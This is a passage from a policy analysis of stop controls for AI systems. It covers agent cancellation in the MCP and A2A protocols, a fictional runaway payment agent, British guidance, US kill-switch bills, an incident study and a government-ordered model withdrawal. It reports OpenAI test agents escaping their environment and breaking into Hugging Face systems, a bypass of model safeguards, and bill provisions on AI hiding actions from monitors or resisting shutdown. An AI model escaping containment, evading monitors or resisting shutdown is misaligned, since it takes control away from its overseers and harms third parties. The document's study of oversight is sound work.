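Several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, announced that she had asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The case for speed is that without a standard, providers have to work out for themselves what Article 14 requires, and their solutions will differ even more.

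The German comment period on the oversight draft ended on 7 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the enquiry. A positive vote is not certain. The quality management draft, EN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026 on both the number of countries in favour and the population-weighted vote. It drew 1,288 comments.

That failure delayed EN 18286 only briefly. By July, the standard was on Luxembourg's list of published standards. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), dated 2 December, reports that it is the first AI Act standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow it now have a presumption of conformity with the Act's rules on quality management, but not with those on human oversight.

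Governments have also postponed the deadlines. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The oversight standard could still be late. The catalogue entry for the logging draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, a year after its enquiry began. If the oversight draft takes as long, it will appear in August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then has to check it against the Act before citing it. That would leave less than four months for the check and for providers of recruitment software to adapt their products. Some providers will probably have to design their stop controls before they know whether the standard will give them a presumption of conformity.

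## Stopping and monitoring software agents that cross company systems

An employer that screens applicants with one recruitment system has only that system to stop, but an AI agent often works through accounts and services that belong to several companies. Perez points out that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. For example, someone could press stop and see no further activity on the agent's screen while another company's computer carries out a request the agent made a minute earlier.

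An agent's harness, the software that connects its model to files, accounts and tools, determines which actions the agent can take. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that even a convincing instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools. A stop should therefore work whether or not the agent follows the instruction.

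### One payment agent and four companies

Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop.

Suppose a furniture retailer rents such an agent to pay its suppliers. A software company runs the harness on its own servers, an AI company runs the model, and a payments company moves the money five minutes after accepting each instruction. (The example and its figures are illustrative.)

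On a Friday evening, the agent starts paying 200 invoices, sending a payment instruction every 15 seconds. After ten minutes, an accountant notices that it is paying invoices the retailer settled last month. By then, the agent has sent 40 instructions. The payments company has released the money for 20 of them and is still holding the other 20. The table shows what a stop at each of five points would do.

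| Where the stop happens | Who can make it | What it ends | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The AI company | New decisions by the model | Actions already queued in the harness, and the 20 held payments |
| Harness | The software company, or the retailer if it has a stop button | The agent's run, including queued actions | The 20 held payments |
| Credentials | The retailer or the payments company | New payment instructions from the agent | The 20 held payments, and other work such as emailing suppliers |
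| Payment service | The payments company | The 20 held payments and any new ones | The agent, which may look for another way to pay |
| Network | The retailer | The agent's access to the retailer's own systems | The agent's link to the payments company, which doesn't pass through the retailer's network |

None of these stops reverses the 20 payments already sent. The retailer would have to ask the suppliers to return the money or deduct it from future bills. It would also have to correct its accounts if the agent had recorded the second payments there.

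The accountant's most obvious choice is to press the stop button on the agent's screen, which halts the harness and prevents the other 160 payments. But if she then takes five minutes to reach the payments company, the 20 held payments go out too. If she called the payments company first, it could stop those 20 and hold any new instructions while she stopped the agent. But it might hold everything from the retailer, including wages due that evening. On a factory line, the maker decides in advance which machines each emergency stop covers. The retailer and the payments company would similarly need to decide in advance which payments to hold.

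Revoking the agent's credentials could leave the accountant unable to cancel the held payments if she and the agent share an account. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* shows that, on Google's service, a program needs authorised credentials to cancel an agent's task. She can avoid this problem if the agent has its own identity.

Credentials that expire cut off an agent's access even when nobody is watching it. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. A one-hour credential would not help the retailer, since the whole run takes 50 minutes. A 15-minute credential that a person had to renew would limit the damage to 60 payments, but someone would have to approve a renewal four times an hour.

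Even the model service may have no single switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies could turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across several computers. The harness in the payment example could be set up to switch to another company's model when the first stops responding. This is a sensible precaution against ordinary faults, but it would defeat a stop at the model service.

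IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to stop AI built into business software. Both probably need a way to do so. A customer such as a retailer knows when its payments are wrong, while the vendor can halt a fault that affects all its customers. Earlier guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

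Homeland Security Newswire recommends testing the arrangement with a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any systems. The drill should also cover agents that work as a team. For the retailer, it would have to include the payments company. Otherwise, the agent could pass even if 20 test payments went out five minutes later.

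### Cancellation messages between programs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), two sets of rules for messages between programs, already include a way to cancel work. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), MCP standardizes how an agent uses a tool, and A2A standardizes how one agent delegates work to another. The retailer's harness could use MCP to call the payment service directly, or A2A to give the job to an agent run by the payments company.

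In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the harness contains a client that sends requests to a server, which provides the tool. MCP's *Cancellation* (2026) sets out two ways to cancel a request. A client linked directly to the server program, usually on the same computer, sends a `notifications/cancelled` message with the request's ID and, optionally, a reason. A client connected over the web closes the connection for that request, and the server must treat this as a cancellation.

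The server "should" then stop the work, free the resources it was using and send no response. In these specifications, "should" is a recommendation and "must" is an obligation. The server may ignore the message if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it, or cannot cancel it.

Wireless machine controls can treat a lost radio signal in much the same way, with the same risk of needless stops.

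For longer jobs, Model Context Protocol's optional *Tasks* extension lets a server turn a request into a task, which the client then checks from time to time. The client has to support the extension, but only the server controls whether a request becomes a task. A task can outlast the connection, and a client that crashes can find it again after restarting. Closing a laptop could therefore cancel a payment run on one server but leave it running on another, depending on whether the server created a task.

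To cancel a task, the client sends `tasks/cancel`. The server must acknowledge the message but doesn't have to stop the work, an arrangement the extension calls "cooperative". The task's status may remain "working", and the task may even finish normally. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the message. If the accountant's screen removed the task from its list then, she would probably assume that the payments had stopped, and the screen couldn't show her if they continued.

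A2A does not guarantee cancellation either. A client sends a Cancel Task request with the task's ID, and the other agent's server attempts to cancel the task and returns its updated state. According to the A2A specification, "success is not guaranteed", because the task may have finished or reached a stage at which the server does not support cancellation. A client that tries to cancel a finished task gets an error message, which is more helpful than MCP's empty acknowledgement.

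*Cancel Agent Task*, Agno's documentation for its A2A tools, explains that a "canceled" status acknowledges the intention to cancel but does not prove that an active worker has stopped. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, also allows the receiver of a cancellation to carry on and send its normal response.

There are good reasons not to require every recipient to stop on request. The payments company can't cancel a payment it has already released, and a message may arrive just after the work ends. A server that dropped a database update halfway could cause more damage than one that finished it. But rules that allow for these cases also allow a server to keep running when it could stop safely. A stricter rule could require the server to stop at the next safe point or report why it can't, and to list the effects that remain. The payments company could still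 protect its records, and the accountant would know which 20 payments she has to recover.

### Task states

Both protocols also standardize the task states that a program can monitor. A2A has nine, including a placeholder for "unspecified".

| Situation | State in MCP Tasks | State in A2A |
|---|---|---|
| The server has accepted the task but not begun | No separate state | Submitted |
| Work is under way | Working | Working |
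| The task needs information from the client | Input required | Input required |
| The task needs the client to prove its identity or authority | No separate state | Auth required |
| The task has finished | Completed | Completed |
| The task has failed | Failed | Failed |
| The task has ended through cancellation | Cancelled | Canceled |
| The agent has refused the task | No separate state | Rejected |

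The two lists are similar enough that one screen could show tasks from both protocols with the same symbols, but the software would need to check more than the status names. In MCP, "completed" includes tasks where the tool ran and returned an error, so a screen that showed a green tick for every completed task could put one next to a failed payment.

Neither protocol has a state for a task that stopped halfway and left some of its effects in place. If the retailer had submitted all 200 invoices as one task, "canceled" could mean that 20 suppliers had been paid twice or that none had. An MCP server can add an explanatory message, but the message is optional and the server's maker chooses the wording.

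A person who looks closer may also learn little more. Ghumare notes that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client sees its task states but not its tools, memory, model or internal plan. This lets the payments company keep its methods private, but the accountant might see only "working" for half an hour, without knowing whether the other agent is checking the invoices or paying them.

How current the status is depends on how the client gets it. The client can request the state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or have the server send updates to an address the client has registered. In the MCP extension's example, the client checks every five seconds, so the accountant's screen could show "working" for a few seconds after the last payment had gone. That delay matters little for an invoice run but could matter for an agent that trades shares.

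### From a message to a button

The protocols define the cancellation message that one program sends to another, but the maker of the harness chooses the button, its label and its position. Two products could therefore send the same message from controls that look nothing alike.

MCP's cancellation rules recommend that an application show when someone has requested cancellation. The screen might read "Stopping" until the server reports a final state, then "Stopped". The payment example needs a third message, such as "Stopped, 20 payments sent", because an accountant who reads only "Stopped" may not check whether any payments were sent.

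Users cannot assume that every agent has a basic stop control. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop control for some products in their index, and some business platforms had no way to stop one agent on its own. A retailer with a faulty payment agent on such a platform would have to halt its customer service and stock agents too, so its staff might reasonably hesitate to stop it.

Perez has since studied about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents under rules Perez had fixed in advance, and 1,213 remained in the analysis. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while for economic and informational harms the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. An agent halted in time is less likely to appear in a collection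 of harmful incidents, so the 80% is not a failure rate for stop buttons. But the finding on agents supports the case for building better controls before arguing about who may use them.

Some companies are adding stops that users don't see. Axios reports that OpenAI uses an AI monitor to watch its agents' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, and aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". According to Gulf News, staff paged about the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or the activity should pause. At the payment agent's pace, it could make another 120 payments in that time. IT Brew describes Nvidia's Sentry, launched on 28 September 2026, as hardware-level protection meant to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their boundaries. OpenAI's system protects against its own agents and Nvidia's against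 those on a customer's machines, but neither gives users a control they would recognise in another product.

Companies have agreed on messages far more quickly than standards bodies usually agree on interfaces. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding organisations. IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A in August, and the project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, about 11 months after the first release. An ISO project can take 36 months to reach its final vote. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation.

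MCP has also spread widely, with close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when the current specification was released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers have a strong reason to adopt the same messages, because their agents can't use each other's services without them. Standardizing the stop button is less pressing for them, since a person who can't find it will usually keep looking.

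Rapid development also makes guidance outdated quickly. Ghumare wrote in August 2026 that almost everything in the previous year's A2A guides, including his own, was now wrong at the level of individual data fields. Developers can update a program to support old and new versions side by side, but people who have learned a stop control can't adapt as easily. A common stop button would therefore have to change much less often than the messages behind it.

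### Finding the operator of an unknown agent

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing where it came from. Only OpenAI could halt the agents themselves.

Perez writes that OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days later, apparently counting from Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and the discovery to 20 July, so OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own about a week after the attack ended.

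A shared stop message would not have helped Hugging Face that week, because it had nobody to send the message to. It needed a way to find the operator and reach someone there with the authority to act. San Francisco's dispatchers, by contrast, knew which company to call about stalled robotaxis but spent much of the evening on hold.

The NCSC addressed identification in interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents with AI agents. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that organisations should make it as easy as possible for others to see that an agent's activity comes from them. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives two emerging methods. Operators can use internet addresses that support reverse lookups, so that anyone who sees traffic from an address can find the name attached to it. They can also add identifying information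 to the messages their agents send.

In the payment example, a supplier that received two payments and a confusing email could then tell that an agent had sent the email, and which retailer to call. Labels are less reliable for an agent that has escaped its controls, because its traffic may leave by a route that doesn't add them. Labels that the operator's network adds automatically should be more reliable than labels the agent adds itself, but they work only for traffic that passes through that network. Criminals have no reason to label their agents, but clear labels from honest operators would still save time, since a victim could rule those operators out or phone them.

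### Britain's advice on pulling the plug

The NCSC also advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. Turner reports that, besides stopping the agent's own process, the organisation may have to restrict network access quickly and cut communication between the agents and the model infrastructure. These three measures correspond to the harness, the network and the model service in the payment example. The retailer controls only its own network, so to follow the advice fully it would need the software company to provide the other two stops, probably under a contract.

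How closely a person watches an agent depends on the risk. The NCSC distinguishes three arrangements: people approve actions in advance, people monitor the agent and can intervene, or the agent runs without human review. A retailer could combine the first two by letting the agent pay familiar suppliers while a person watches, and requiring approval before it pays into a new bank account or pays an invoice again. The check for repeat payments would have stopped the Friday run at its first payment.

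The advice is also to give each agent its own identity, separate from those of human users, with access only to what its task requires and credentials that last as short a time as possible. Logs should be hard to alter, so that investigators can trust them, and available in near real time, so that staff can use them during an incident. Organisations may want to run early experiments in office hours, when more people are available to intervene, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

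All of this guidance describes what an operator should be able to do, but it doesn't specify a symbol, button or message for every operator to use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, formal guidance will eventually replace it, so the NCSC could still add something more specific.

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and maintain visibility of their agents. It also suggests they consider reducing or eliminating a low-value repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent, which would remove the need for a stop control.

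### An American bill on inventories and access

In the United States, a proposed law would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for finding and controlling agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) lists what the standards would help organisations do:

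- keep a continuous, readable inventory of every agent on their systems
- verify who built and operates each agent, without relying on the vendor's word
- monitor agents in real time, including for behaviour outside their approved limits
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access and actions at any time.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that NIST would have a year after the bill became law to produce the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. This could have a wide effect, because a vendor that builds an inventory and access controls for the government can sell them to everyone else. Axios also notes that AI bills have made little progress in Congress this session. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with shutting down the most powerful AI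 systems.

The inventory would help most with agents that an organisation has forgotten about or never knew it had. Employees can start agents themselves, and suppliers can build them into other software. If the retailer's accountant discovers that an unknown agent is sending payments, she has to work out which company made it before she can look for its stop button. An inventory could give her the agent's name, its operator, the accounts it uses and a person to call.

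It could also give the customer a common control without requiring vendors to agree on how their products look. Sherlock describes benefits of routing agents through a gateway where staff can inspect their tool requests. If the retailer's payment, stock and customer service agents all used one gateway, the accountant could block any of them from the same screen. She would have to learn only that screen, although another employer might have a different one. The gateway would not cover an agent that ran on a vendor's servers and contacted other companies directly, as the payment agent does, unless the retailer required the vendor to route the agent through it.

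Agents from different companies need compatible names and identities to appear in one inventory. Infoblox, which supports the bill, praises it for promoting "open, vendor-agnostic, and interoperable discovery standards" built on the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. Gottheimer's summary of the standards does not mention the domain name system. Infoblox and another supporter, the domain seller GoDaddy, both have a commercial interest in this approach, but it has the advantage that the system already works across companies and countries, so a British hospital could look up an American company's agent the same way an American bank could.

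A name would help the hospital find an operator faster, but it would still need somebody to answer. The bill's sponsors describe powers for organisations to control agents on their own systems, but do not mention a duty on operators to respond when an outsider reports that one of their agents is causing harm. NIST could add a standard contact point to each agent's record, with a message for reporting harm and a time limit for acknowledging it. The operator would decide whether to stop the agent, so a false report couldn't halt someone's business by itself. A company in Hugging Face's position could send its evidence to that contact point on the first day.

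## Government powers to order an AI system shut down

A contact point would have let Hugging Face report the agents attacking it, but the agents' operator would still have decided whether to stop them. If an operator refuses or doesn't answer, someone else needs the legal power to order a shutdown. Few countries have written that power into their AI laws. In the United States it has only been proposed in bills, although a government order in June 2026 still led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide.

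### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes a legal problem sound like an engineering one. The latest version of *The Law of Stop*, dated 4 October 2026, asks four questions about any stop:

- What can people stop, at what point, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and over whose objection?
- What evidence justifies stopping it?
- Whose knowledge counts in making or contesting that decision?

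Deciding to shut down an AI model that thousands of companies use is much harder than deciding to stop an escalator. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, and a trapped sleeve is enough evidence to do so without an expert's opinion. With an AI model, an official may have the authority to stop it while the company that runs it has the controls and most of the evidence.

### The laws in force

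The table applies the second and third questions to the main AI laws, using Perez's account of them. All are binding except the Seoul commitments, which are voluntary.

| Instrument | Who may order a stop | What stops | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (article from 2020) | The head of any central government agency | An AI system in operation | Imminent harm to life or body |
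| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (January 2026) | The science and ICT minister | The operator's violation, which may mean ending a service | A breach of safety duties, found by an investigation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (March 2026) | The competent state agency | The system, through temporary suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| China, measures on human-like AI services (July 2026) | Regulators, chiefly the cyberspace authorities | User registration or the service | For a full stop, the provider's refusal to make corrections |
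| EU AI Act | National market surveillance authorities | The system's sale or use | A breach of the Act, or a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Nobody outside the company | Development or deployment of a model | The company's own judgement of the risk |

Korea's older law comes closest to a government emergency stop. An agency head can require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a control it doesn't have. The law also doesn't settle which agency acts, and two ministries could send conflicting requests about the same system. The 2026 law mentions the emergency shutdown only once, in a provision on funding research into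 how to implement it.

Under Vietnam's AI law, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authority. The authority can also order a suspension or recall itself, whether or not the company has failed to act. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the authority can ask for a suspension if it finds a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. Existing systems may therefore be easier to suspend before an incident than new ones.

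China's measures cover services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and keep the records. It must also plan for the end of a service and notify users beforehand. A regulator's order ends one service, but the underlying model could keep running in other products.

In the EU, Article 14 requires a stop function for the people overseeing a system, but public authorities may not use it. Authorities can instead give the operator of a non-compliant system up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and impose their own restrictions if the operator doesn't comply. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. This procedure could deal with recruitment software that misreads foreign degrees at hundreds of companies, but it is too slow to stop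 a system that sends all its rejections in five minutes.

The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, the kind that other companies build products on. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement on stopping an AI system, and only three of those (the EU AI Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law) apply to systems in operation. None of the forty fully specifies how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may restart. No instrument in force covers the servers an agent runs on, their chips or their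 power supply.

Perez's survey understates what governments can do because it leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI. California, for example, can suspend a robotaxi company's permit under vehicle law. The gap in government powers is probably widest for general-purpose software, which has no established regulator of its own.

### What stopped harmful systems in practice

Perez drew the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently code the other 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been possible. AI was incidental in 187 cases, which left 1,213.

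A stop counted only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off duty within days, but this did not count as a stop because the collision was already over.

By this definition, 972 incidents had no stop. The other 241 ended in five ways:

- a company or other private institution withdrew the system (76)
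- a government agency ordered a stop (58)
- a court ordered one (41)
- a platform or cloud provider cut the system off (34)
- a technical cut-off inside the system worked in real time (32).

Agencies and courts therefore stopped about 8% of all the systems. The orders Perez gives as examples did not depend on special AI laws. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

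In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but by Perez's classification either the legal authority or the technical means was missing.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
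| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The legal share depends heavily on one coding rule. Deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms counted as legal gaps because what was mainly missing was a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. Perez accepts that a reader could call many of these gaps technical, because nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Moving half of the 236 informational cases to the technical column would lower the overall legal share from 80% to 61%.

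Of the 51 physical cases with a technical gap, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, and most of these concerned self-harm or bad medical advice. These systems needed some way to recognise a dangerous conversation and end it, which a brake or a red button would not have provided.

For agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision, the technical means to stop the system were missing in 30 cases and the legal authority in five. But the 30 include 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents, so they provide little evidence about software such as the retailer's payment agent. The case for better stop controls on software agents rests more on how they work than on these numbers.

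Using language models as coders let Perez cover the whole corpus twice, and fixing the rules beforehand left less room to choose convenient answers. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Adjusted for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez resolved the disagreements under a procedure set in advance and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm.

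Agreement between the models doesn't prove that they were right. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed and changed five. These cases were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the error rate for the whole corpus is probably lower, but two models from rival companies can evidently make the same mistake. There is no agreement figure for the choice between legal and technical gaps.

The finding that most reported incidents had no stop is more robust, because resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share from 80% to about 86%.

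### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Perez, Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Fable 5 used classifiers to detect requests about cyber security, biology and chemistry and send them to a weaker model.

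Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US export-control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

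CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order applied by nationality rather than location. It barred a Brazilian engineer in Boston but not an American in São Paulo, and their connections would not necessarily show their nationalities.

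A company could prepare for another such order by checking its users' nationality in advance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. These checks would make a future halt narrower, but they would require collecting citizenship records from people who only want to use a chatbot.

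The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no specific details of its concern. Perez reports that the government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. It has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders can't judge whether the evidence justified the directive.

Anthropic complied but disagreed. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that the company's safeguards aimed to make bypasses either narrow or expensive, with monitoring to catch attacks. The company had therefore expected a narrow bypass. It also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new model releases, according to the summary *Anthropic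 Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

The point about other models is fairly good, since withdrawing one product achieves little if attackers can switch to another. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and no independent body was responsible for checking it. The company did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

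Access came back in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez notes that current laws on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged return, which requires evidence before a restart. In this case, the company and the government had to work out the conditions while customers waited.

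Many of those customers were in countries whose governments had no part in the decision. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes growing wariness abroad of the US government's control over American models. It cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

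### The American proposals

According to Perez, no AI-specific law in the United States gives an authority the power to halt a running system. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither includes a power to interrupt the model. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until one of the operator's staff had reviewed the exchange.

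The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offered such a system, or a product containing one, to others and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

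Covered companies would have to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

The third ability would allow a much narrower stop than Anthropic's in June if the company could identify the right accounts, but it would not have solved the nationality problem by itself. The revenue threshold also matters for agents that work across several companies' systems. In the payment example, the AI company might be covered while a smaller software company running the harness was not. An order could then stop the model without cancelling payments already queued in the harness.

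The Secretary could order a stop after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control.

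The definition of loss of control is broad. It includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which could describe much ordinary misbehaviour by AI agents. The main safeguard is that a shutdown order must be proportionate to the incident.

In another respect, the definition is narrow. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the bill covers only companies that offer their systems to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not cover the kind of event its sponsors cited to support it. An exemption for testing makes sense because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, but the exemption should probably end once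 a system leaves the test environment.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this, for example through an audit or inspection. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the stop would remain in force meanwhile. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

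Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so defying an order would be ruinous. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to keep defying it for some time, although the department could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

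The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for turning a system back on. Perez proposes two rules that would have been useful in June: emergency orders should lapse after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary, and they should state what must happen before the system restarts.

The bill would also give the department 180 days after enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting down covered systems. These standards could give companies a common procedure, or at least common terms, but the bill doesn't require a common control.

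Republican Senator John Kennedy has proposed a simpler duty in the AI Emergency Button Act. Companies selling advanced AI models in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, but they would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the committee as further delay.

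Paul's objection is reasonable against an open-ended duty. Cost and revenue thresholds like those in the Kill Switch Act would address much of it, since few medical software companies would meet them. Kennedy's bill has a different weakness, because a company that disputes the danger, as Anthropic did in June, could decline to use its switch.

A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could therefore act before any harm occurred, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires an incident first. Evidence would matter even more under the FRONTIER Act, because predicting a catastrophe is harder than confirming an incident. The bill as introduced would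 also bar states from adding some obligations, while Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse in early January and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House, which should help the bill. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of the new majority's AI legislation as still unclear.

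## Why companies and countries have not agreed on one interface

None of the American bills would make different companies' stop controls look or work alike. Companies that wanted a common control would first have to agree on what counts as having stopped, which currently varies between their products.

### Two agents that stop "in one second"

Suppose two vendors each sell hotels an agent that changes room prices on a booking site, and both advertise that it stops within one second. Vendor A measures from the press of the button until the screen shows "Stopped". Vendor B measures until the last price changes on the booking site. (The vendors and all their figures are fictional.)

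The two agents work the same way. In each, the main program produces five price changes a second and adds them to a queue, which sends them to the booking site at the same rate. A helper program changes one more price every two seconds, using its own credential, which lasts ten minutes. When a manager presses stop, 60 changes are waiting in the queue and the helper's credential has six minutes left.

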